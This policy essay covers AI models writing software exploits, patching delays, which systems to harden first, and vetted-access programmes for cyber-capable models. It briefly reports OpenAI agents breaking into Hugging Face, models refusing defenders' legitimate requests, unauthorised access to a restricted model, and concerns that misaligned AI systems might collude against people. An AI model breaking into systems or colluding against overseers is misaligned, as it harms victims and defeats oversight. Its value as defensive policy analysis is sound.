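In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that time remains. They chose 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. For Firefox, each model received the published change and copies of the engine from before and after it, but not the maintainers' test for the flaw. Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs and Microsoft's short public notices.

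Each model had three attempts per flaw, with no internet access. The researchers first checked whether the model could trigger the flaw and crash the program, then whether it could turn the crash into a full exploit. On Firefox, a full exploit had to read a secret file that the engine should not be able to reach. On Windows, it had to give an ordinary user account complete control.

| | Firefox engine (18 fixes) | Windows kernel (21 fixes) |
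|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Full exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Full exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. The public model, Opus 4.8, was nearly as good at causing crashes but much worse at exploiting them. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploitation.

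Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it downloads updates by itself and only needs a restart. Even so, the median fix in the study had been visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users could get it in a release. If a fix is visible for *G* days before it reaches a machine and an attacker needs *E* days to write an exploit, the machine is exposed for *G* − *E* days. If *G* is 19 and *E* is 30, the attacker is too late. If *E* falls to half a day, the machine is exposed for 18 and a half days. Mozilla can do little about *E*, so it has tried to shorten *G* by moving its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

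Windows users face a similar problem. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart on day 11. Companies often use Microsoft's forecasts of exploitation to decide which patches are urgent, and these forecasts may also be out of date. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

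Turning a laboratory exploit into an attack takes more work. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers must also find targets and avoid detection. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, but those safeguards matter less now that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can write such exploits too.

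Organisations are slower still to install patches. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data are from February, before Mythos Preview, so organisations may have sped up since. Attackers move much faster. Among the exploited flaws tracked by the security vendor Rapid7, 71% were first attacked within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

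The harm Rescorla describes from publishing a fix is therefore high for a slow organisation, and a large round of repairs can make things worse at first.

### Equipment that can't stop for an update

Industrial and medical equipment takes even longer to patch. Xiao and colleagues mention fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can change, and guarantees that a system will stay running. A water plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can restart a pump controller to install a patch, and if the patch goes wrong, the pump may not start again. A hospital often can't change the software in an infusion pump itself and has to wait for the manufacturer, which must first test that the changed pump still delivers the right dose.

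Shared code adds another delay. Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a free library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website's identity to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have fixed the library, but a device maker that uses it has to notice the fix, put it into new firmware, test it and send it out, and then the owner has to install it. If the maker has gone out of business or dropped the product, the fix never reaches the device, though the dashboard still lists the flaw as patched.

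In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET similarly argue that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but that it is harder to check that the patches work and deploy them without causing problems, especially in infrastructure that is fragile, short-staffed and always running. They want the government to lead that work. Even with better models or longer early access, operators would still have to schedule maintenance shutdowns to install patches.

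### What automated patching has achieved

AI models can also write the fixes. The largest public test was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. To score, a patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the program's other functions.

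In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task. The result shows that the full sequence from search to tested patch could already be automated in 2025, with models far weaker than today's. But the competition did not require maintainers to accept the patches or anyone to install them on a million machines.

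Commercial tools still require human approval. Claude Security now scans with Mythos 5 and suggests a fix for each finding, but a person must review and approve every patch. One good reason for this is that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, as shown in work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode that The Hacker News cites. Another is that a patch can remove a flaw and still be wrong. For example, a model could fix the overflow in the invented database server by rejecting any name longer than 20 characters, which would pass a test for the flaw but lock out some customers. A good set of tests would catch that, but many small projects don't have one.

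Better patch-writing also shortens only part of the delay. Suppose maintainers fix a flaw in two weeks, Anthropic's average, and an organisation installs the fix 87 days later, the median in Moody's data. Writing the patch instantly would cut the 101-day total by 14 days. It could save much more of the time reports spend waiting for a maintainer, if maintainers can approve a tested patch in an hour rather than spend days investigating a bare report. The curl results suggest that reports will have to become more accurate first, since a patch for something that isn't a vulnerability still takes time to reject.

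Automation helps most when one organisation controls every step. A cloud company can have a model find a flaw in its own service, then write and test a fix. An engineer can approve the fix and the company can install it on all its servers that same day, before any attacker has seen the change. A volunteer project can also automate writing and testing fixes, but its users still have to install them.

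## Which systems to harden first

At their recent pace, open-source maintainers can repair fewer than a fifth of the projected serious flaws during a head start of five to seven months, so someone has to choose which systems to fix first. Anyone who wants AI release to wait for hardening must also choose, because the condition has to name the systems it covers. Few systems are critical in every sense of the word, so the usual first question, which systems are "critical", has no single answer.

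### Five criteria

A system's reach is the number of people who depend on it. Severity is how much each of them suffers when it fails, and recovery time is how long the failure lasts. Exposure is the chance that a serious attack succeeds, which depends on how many usable flaws the system has, how easily attackers can get to it and how much they want to break it. Return on effort is the share of the risk that a given amount of work removes.

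Suppose a successful attack on a system would cost *N* people *h* dollars each per day for *D* days, and attackers have a chance *p* of succeeding in any one year. If a year's work by a security team would remove a share *e* of that chance, the work is worth roughly *p* × *e* × *N* × *h* × *D* dollars, the amount by which it lowers the expected annual loss.

The criteria often conflict. A streaming service with 200 million viewers has far more reach than a water plant that serves 200,000 people, but if it fails, the viewers lose only entertainment. Nuclear command has the greatest severity but, hopefully, very little exposure. Large technology companies have engineers who can put a new model to use within days, but these companies are already the best protected. A small hospital has more to gain but may have nobody free to do the work.

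### From water plants to model weights

Most other activity depends on lifeline services. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the US government counts four: energy, water, transport and communications. Health care is not on that list, although an attack on it can hurt people quickly. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service cut staff off from patient records and forced hospitals to cancel surgeries, according to allAfrica's *Cybersecurity Is the Infrastructure Africa Is Forgetting to Build* (2026).

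*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that a power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged bridge, rail line or water plant could take days. Searching for flaws in these services is often a poor investment, because repairs at one plant rarely carry over to another with different equipment. The money is usually better spent on isolation and manual operation.

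Ee and Kraprayoon put nuclear command, control and communications first among military systems. Leaders rely on these sensors, links and procedures to learn of an attack and order a response. An attacker who faked a warning or cut a link at the wrong moment could help start a nuclear war. Outsiders can't tell how exposed the systems are because governments keep the details secret. Armed forces also depend on civilian infrastructure such as ports, which is probably much easier to attack.

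Hardening shared open-source components protects a lot of systems for the effort involved, because maintainers fix the code once for everybody. These components are also valuable to attackers, because one compromise can reach everyone who uses them. For example, attackers slipped code into LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agent frameworks rely on, and it stole login details from anyone who installed the compromised package.

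Companies have too little reason to secure shared code themselves, as Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Suppose a thousand banks use the same library. A flaw in it costs each bank an expected $10,000, and finding and fixing the flaw costs $100,000. No single bank would pay for the work, although it would prevent $10 million in expected losses across all of them. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore want institutions to coordinate their scanning and share what they find.

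Network edge devices, such as firewalls and the VPN appliances that let staff connect from home, sit between an organisation's network and the internet, so attackers can reach them from anywhere. Breaking into one often gives attackers access to the network behind it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in such devices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, used flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco appliances to enter critical networks. Relatively few manufacturers make these devices, so defenders can greatly reduce exposure by working with them, provided customers install the fixes.

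Update systems are dangerous because computers install whatever they deliver. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Identity systems control who can log in, so an attacker who takes one over can pose as any user. In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government did this with a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at US government agencies.

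Cloud providers run the computers on which thousands of other organisations keep their systems, so a repair or a failure at a provider reaches all of its customers at once. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about this kind of shared dependence than about new types of attack.

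Hardware flaws are rare, but Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, affected most of the world's computer processors. Owners can't replace a chip with a software update, and old chips may stay in service for decades. Ee and Kraprayoon would work on hardware only if capacity is left over, and would use the head start to prepare workarounds.

The last candidate is the AI developers' own model weights. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that restricting a model to selected defenders makes it a more valuable target, and that contractors and partners must also guard their access. Developers should secure the weights before almost everything else, because a theft would cut short the head start defenders have to harden other systems. Securing the weights matters less for cyber defence as rivals catch up, because attackers don't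 need to steal a model once they can download an equally good one for free.

### Lists and scores

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure in the United States, starts from services rather than machines. It lists 55 *National Critical Functions*, which are so vital that their disruption would have "a debilitating effect" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. They are grouped into connect (9), distribute (9), manage (24) and supply (13). CISA breaks each function down into systems and then assets. "Supply water", for example, includes public water systems, which include treatment plants. Analysts can use this breakdown to trace how a failure in one sector spreads to others.

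The list of functions is unranked, so "educate and train" has the same standing as "generate electricity". In 2019 CISA planned a tiered risk register to set priorities among them, but three years later GAO found the agency still breaking the functions into parts. Most of the officials and infrastructure operators GAO interviewed had not been involved in the work, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals.

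An older US programme ranks individual assets. An asset reaches the top level only if its loss would pass at least two of four thresholds, for deaths, economic damage, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. The programme ranks by consequence alone, ignoring exposure and return on effort, and one CISA adviser called the estimates behind its list "a total guess". It also handles cyberattacks badly. If one flaw let an attacker shut down 300 small water plants in a week, the total harm could be enormous even though no single plant came near a threshold. Water officials told GAO that the list could include a major hospital but omit its water system, even though the hospital would have to evacuate without water.

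For open-source software, the Open Source Security Foundation has a Criticality Score that runs from 0 to 1. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula:

*C* = (1 ÷ Σ*α*<sub>i</sub>) × Σ[*α*<sub>i</sub> × log(1 + *S*<sub>i</sub>) ÷ log(1 + max(*S*<sub>i</sub>, *T*<sub>i</sub>))]

Each *S*<sub>i</sub> is a measurement of the project, such as its number of contributors. *T*<sub>i</sub> is the value that earns a full score of 1, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that measurement. If *T*<sub>i</sub> is 5,000 contributors, a project with 70 scores about 0.5 and a project with one scores 0.08.

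According to Phoronix's *Open Source Security Foundation's Criticality Score 2.0 Debuts*, the measurements also include a project's age, how often its developers change the code, and how many issues they have recently closed. Most of these favor active projects, so a library with little activity and a single tired maintainer scores poorly on them no matter how many products depend on it, even though it may need help most. XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, was in roughly that position when an attacker won its maintainer's trust and planted a back door, which an engineer found by chance in 2024.

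The Census II study looked instead at which packages companies and public bodies used in their applications. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, computed the Criticality Score for 1,342 of these packages. The average was only 0.45, and few of their projects were among the 200 highest-scoring for each programming language. One reason is that the score can't count the closed commercial products that use a package. A defender who relied on either measure alone would miss many projects that rank highly on the other, so the foundation's programme for securing critical projects starts from both.

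### Five systems, two orders

The following example uses invented numbers for five of the candidates. A team-year is one security team's work for a year.

| System | People affected | Loss per person per day | Days to recover | Chance of a successful attack in a year | Share of that chance removed by one team-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN appliance | 20 million | $10 | 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Open-source library | 200 million | $5 | 2 | 10% | 40% |
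| Regional water utility | 1 million | $100 | 30 | 5% | 40% |
| Cloud identity service | 300 million | $20 | 2 | 2% | 10% |
| Nuclear command network | 200 million | $100 | 500 | 1 in a million | 10% |

Two planners could draw opposite conclusions from these figures. A planner who wants to minimise expected loss would send the first team wherever it prevents the most, while one who wants to minimise the worst case would start with the system whose failure could cause the largest loss, however unlikely.

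| System | Loss if an attack succeeds | Expected loss per year | Prevented by one team-year | Order by expected loss prevented | Order by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN appliance | $1 billion | $300 million | $150 million | 1 | 5 |
| Open-source library | $2 billion | $200 million | $80 million | 2 | 4 |
| Regional water utility | $3 billion | $150 million | $60 million | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud identity service | $12 billion | $240 million | $24 million | 4 | 2 |
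| Nuclear command network | $10 trillion | $10 million | $1 million | 5 | 1 |

These numbers were picked to produce a complete reversal, which is unusual. But the conflict behind it is real, because systems whose failure would be disastrous tend to be better protected already. The identity service has the second-highest expected loss but ranks fourth because its owner has already made the cheap improvements.

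The nuclear network's rank depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, a team-year of hardening prevents $100 million in expected losses and the network moves up to second. This is a good reason not to rely on expected loss for disasters that nobody recovers from. But under a strict worst-case rule, teams would keep going to the nuclear network and never get to the water utility, because hardening seldom makes a disaster impossible. It seems more sensible to reserve a fixed share of the effort for the few systems whose failure could be catastrophic and allocate the rest according to expected loss.

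Defenders should split their effort across systems rather than finish one before starting the next. If a second team-year on the VPN appliance again halves the remaining chance of compromise, it prevents $75 million in expected loss, which is less than the first team-year on the library would prevent. A planner with five team-years who wants to minimise expected loss would give two to the appliance, two to the library and one to the water utility.

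The calculation also treats the systems as separate, though they rarely are. If the water utility's engineers log in through the VPN appliance, repairing the appliance also protects the water supply. The table therefore undervalues shared components. GAO's case of the hospital and its water system is another example of this mistake.

### How Anthropic chose

Anthropic started Glasswing with companies whose software many others use. The launch partners included 12 large technology firms, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. In all, roughly 50 organisations had access at first. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes them as a small, invitation-only group of US technology, security, financial and open-source firms.

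In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group included industries that were scarce in the first group, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many of the new organisations were vendors that maintain code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

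That figure measures reach. It is a poor guide to severity, since "affect" could mean losing clean water or having to reset a password, and it doesn't measure how much a partner gains from the model. In the invented example, the library, the identity service and the nuclear network pass 100 million. The VPN appliance and the water utility don't, although a team-year spent on either of them prevents more loss than one spent on the identity service. A single water utility would almost never qualify, but a company that makes controllers for hundreds of utilities might. Anthropic also presented the figure as an estimate about most partners, not an entry rule.

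Starting with large software makers was still reasonable for the first weeks. These companies can repair their own code quickly and send the fixes to millions of customers outside Glasswing. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept that all defenders benefit, but see federal agencies and infrastructure operators as less involved. They also want the US government to run a parallel programme, because no vendor will scan or repair the software it writes for itself.

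Their memo also says that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so an organisation with thousands of machines to check may get more protection from a cheaper model that it can run every day. Early access to the strongest model would then matter less to that organisation.

### Organisations that lag behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle with basic precautions. There are a great many of them. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

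Even large and wealthy companies can be trailing-edge. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. In May attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the breach. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that the company automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but Equifax had not finished this work. A better model for finding unknown flaws would not have helped, because Equifax already knew about the flaw and had a patch for it.

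Most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this "security by obscurity" by making each attack cheaper. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000–$10,000 in model usage with Mythos Preview and $50–$100 with the cheapest models. Suppose a clinic could pay a ransom of at most $20,000. An attack that costs $10,000 has to succeed at least half the time to break even, while one that costs $100 needs only one success in 200 attempts. Cheap models fail more often, and criminals have other expenses, but the clinic is now much closer to being worth attacking.

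AI can help these organisations directly, as well as through better software from their suppliers. A tool that listed every machine and program on a network might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But networks differ, so somebody has to adapt such a tool to each one, and trailing-edge organisations lack the staff and money to do that. If they wait for a wave of attacks before they invest, they may all try to hire the same few experts at once.

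Companies that run critical systems don't bear all the harm caused by a break-in. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol. A company that ignores such harm to others will spend too little on security even if it estimates its own risk correctly. This is the main argument for spending public money on security, and it applies most strongly to lifeline services.

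### A "Warp Speed" for defence

Ee and Kraprayoon, who introduced the term "differential access" in 2025, argue that the time gained by restricting a model is wasted unless somebody uses it to equip defenders. They want a government-backed programme like Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. The programme they propose would have three parts: triage, translation and distribution.

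One approach to triage is to start by equipping security firms, cloud companies and others who already protect many customers. Another is to concentrate on lifeline services and parts of the defence industry, where a successful attack would have the most serious consequences. Ee and Kraprayoon propose using CISA's National Critical Functions to narrow the category of "critical infrastructure", which is so broad in US policy that it includes shopping malls.

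Translation means turning a model into a tool that a hospital or water utility can safely operate. National laboratories could build digital twins, which are simulated copies of real control systems, so that engineers can test a tool without risking the water supply. Makers would then improve the tool with its operators, who would let it act alone only after it had proved reliable. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme of this kind for hospitals. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since vendors see little profit in serving small, varied customers.

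For distribution, Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside operators temporarily. A national service programme could train more engineers and send them to operators that can't afford to hire their own. Banks and pension funds, which would lose heavily if shared software or infrastructure failed, could help to pay.

The evidence on trailing-edge organisations supports the emphasis on translation and distribution. Equifax needed people to find and patch its last vulnerable server, and early access to a model would not have provided them. But the same evidence casts doubt on whether security tools can be distributed as quickly as vaccines, because a tool has to be fitted to each network, whereas a vaccine works in much the same way in nearly everyone.

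The programme would also need a very large number of engineers. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. A team of two that spent two weeks at each could visit 13 in six months, so visiting them all in that time would take about 3,800 teams, or 7,700 engineers. In the 2020 financial year, CISA's cybersecurity adviser programme had about 67 staff to cover every sector nationwide. Prioritising the largest few thousand systems would shrink the task, because they serve most of the population. Two weeks may also be enough to disconnect exposed controllers and test backups. Even so, a government that began hiring on the day a developer announced a dangerous model would probably miss most of the head start, so the programme makes sense as a standing service that is ready before the next model arrives.

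Starting with the providers that reach the most organisations is faster, since a security firm with 5,000 small customers can upgrade its service for all of them. But this approach misses organisations that have no security firm, which may well be the weakest. Zorz (2026), in *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model*, reports that Akshay Joshi of the World Economic Forum sees the cyber resilience gap between large and small companies widening.

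### Countries outside the first group

The same choices partly explain why some countries are better protected than others. British banks received access to Mythos Preview at the end of April, as Computer Weekly reports, about three weeks after the announcement. Many banks outside the United States still had no access in May, according to the Financial Times' *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*.

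Poorer countries start with weaker defences. According to World Bank figures reported in *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in Ghana's New Statesman, 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the riskiest financial sectors have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. This comparison exaggerates the effect of income because it includes only the riskiest group of poorer countries but high-income countries in general, though that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

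These countries gain from Glasswing indirectly. A browser patch protects a user in Accra as well as one in Boston, if both install it. Adrian and colleagues expect institutions in poorer countries to install such patches later, because they lack staff and good security habits. Banks in these countries also rely more on small vendors that write custom software and tend to be slow to patch it. Large software makers will not find the flaws in that code. AI is less effective against systems it has not seen before, which gives custom software some protection, but this may not last as models improve.

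Ranking by reach puts such software near the bottom. A payment system that serves eight million people can be indispensable to its country and still have far fewer than 100 million users. Counting losses in dollars makes the bias worse, because people with low incomes have fewer dollars to lose. In the invented example, a water utility whose customers lost $10 a day instead of $100 would drop from third place to fourth, even though they would need water just as much. A fairer measure would count cancelled operations or days without water.

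Adrian and colleagues recommend using scarce computing power to scan the vendors behind poorer countries' financial infrastructure, because one scan can protect many banks. Countries that are still building digital services can plan for isolation and recovery from the start. This may give them more protection for their money than repairing an old system would, since the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) warns that adding security after a system is in use is costly and often ineffective.

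## Vetted early access or wide release

A developer that wants to give defenders early access to a model has to decide who counts as a defender. In April 2026 Anthropic picked about 50 organisations to use Mythos Preview. By the autumn Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran programmes that took applications and checked applicants, and anyone with a passport and a paid Claude account could apply to use a model newer than Mythos Preview. Critics think these programmes still leave out too many defenders and that wide release would make most people safer.

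### How the programmes work

Once Project Glasswing's free credits ran out, members were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June it gave the public Claude Fable 5, which passed risky security requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In August it let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, but they could not give it their own instructions. Anthropic reasons that misuse mostly requires steering the model, so a customer who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk.

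On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers and is part of a set of security products called Daybreak. Google calls its programme Fairwind.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
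| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Exploit development and test attacks, with specialised models |
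| Google, Fairwind | Governments and selected organisations | Finding and repairing flaws, malware analysis, authorised threat simulation |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show government photo identification, describe their security work and, in some cases, take a live selfie. A company must give its registration number and confirm that it has certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks on staff and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or credit for a published vulnerability. The US government helps review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing's members went straight into that tier, but running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a new applicant.

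Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, describes the programme as free, so members pay only for their use of the models.

OpenAI asks individuals who want Daybreak Blue for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Those it approves get fewer refusals from models such as GPT-6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and works only from network addresses the customer has registered.

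The two Daybreak tiers differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is meant for other work, so the test understates its value. But Blue will rarely help a lone researcher write the exploit needed to prove that a flaw is real.

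Google launched Fairwind on 2 September with its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber model and more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their own security teams and must track who uses it. Other Google Cloud customers can run the same repair tool, CodeMender, with publicly available models.

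### Where vetting has failed

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, used details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from another company to guess where the model was hosted. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later, so Anthropic had been slow to notice them or to shut them out.

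David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Small individual risks add up across that many people. If each person has a chance *q* of leaking access in a year, and people act independently, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 5% for 50 people, 39% for 500 and over 99% for 5,000. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, which is a guess, though a reasonable one to plan for.

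A leaked login does less harm than stolen weights, because the developer can cancel it. But a leak becomes more likely as a programme admits more users. This supports giving most users only the results of a scan, so that they have no direct access to leak.

OpenAI reported a different kind of failure in a notice to users, which says the company found an error in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Daybreak Blue and invited them to apply again. The notice doesn't say how many people lost access or whether any of them had misused it. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect the checks to stop all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

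### Saxe's case against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that developers should make their best cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while watching for abuse and responding quickly.

Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. This describes large software companies well but fits open-source projects badly, since wider access would bring their overloaded maintainers even more reports. Saxe also sensibly wants defenders to concentrate on familiar weaknesses such as exposed login pages and out-of-date software, but that work hardly depends on having the newest model.

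Saxe also expects defenders to gain more than attackers from each improvement, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. Saxe adds that AI that helps with scams has been around for years without transforming crime. But unskilled attackers may gain the most from a better model, and a small clinic has more to fear from an attack that anyone can run than from elite hackers.

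Saxe also claims that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. But the illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC has noticed show that some attackers will use monitored systems if they can hide their identities. And if attackers stay away because of monitoring, Saxe's proposal depends on good safeguards just as much as Anthropic's policy does. Identity checks make monitoring easier, since a developer that bans a verified user knows whom it has banned.

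Saxe wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models too, mainly so that the world's servers don't come to depend on Chinese models. Saxe accepts that attackers would benefit but thinks dependence on China is the greater danger. The case for monitored access doesn't support this argument, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

Finally, open-weight models are only a few months behind, so Saxe calls restriction "a losing battle". Brockman instead gives the short lead as the reason OpenAI gave its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first. Both can be right, because Mozilla used those months well but a company that never got access lost that time.

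Saxe's position is strongest on the harm that refusals do. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Brockman advises getting approval before an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is fine for planned work but far too slow for a company already under attack.

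### Gradual exposure

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has a more general objection to containment. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, he argues that many safety measures make the world more fragile because they hold until they fail all at once. In his view, people can build up an "immune system" as models improve if weak models spread first, but they will have had no practice if the first model to escape is a very strong one.

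The two spoke before Mythos Preview existed, and events in 2026 have since partly tested the idea. Open-weight models improved in steps over the summer, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3, rather than going from harmless to dangerous overnight. Defenders who were paying attention had some warning, even though Anthropic was restricting its own model, because other developers kept releasing theirs. Narayanan's worry applies better to theft, which could give an attacker the strongest model in a day.

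Exposure also protects only those who learn from it. After years of attacks on other companies, Equifax still did not keep a proper list of its systems. And someone has to suffer the early attacks that others learn from.

Cotra doubts that defenders would win even with practice. Very powerful AI systems with bad aims might cooperate with one another, so people couldn't count on some systems to keep others in check. She also fears that dangerous capabilities could arrive too quickly for anyone to adapt. Narayanan agrees that the argument assumes the balance favours defenders and that there would be a clear warning if this changed. Evidence that attackers gain more than defenders as models improve would change Narayanan's mind.

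To get that evidence, Narayanan wants more contests like DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. In that contest, automated systems competed against one another and had to defend themselves in seconds. DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge scored how well systems found and repaired flaws, so it can't show which side would win a live contest.

Developers can keep early access and still answer part of the objection by releasing weaker versions along the way. The longer a model stays private, the bigger the jump when the public gets it, and interim releases make that jump smaller. In April Anthropic planned a similar approach for its safeguards, which it would try first on a less dangerous Opus model.

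### Who chooses, and who can check

Vetted access gives a few companies a lot of power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets access can build products its rivals can't match, and those rivals may never learn why they were left out.

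The published rules have helped, but the developers still decide who gets access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the risk that someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Those worries about leakage are reasonable, but they mean an honest hospital supplier could miss out on access because of the country it is in.

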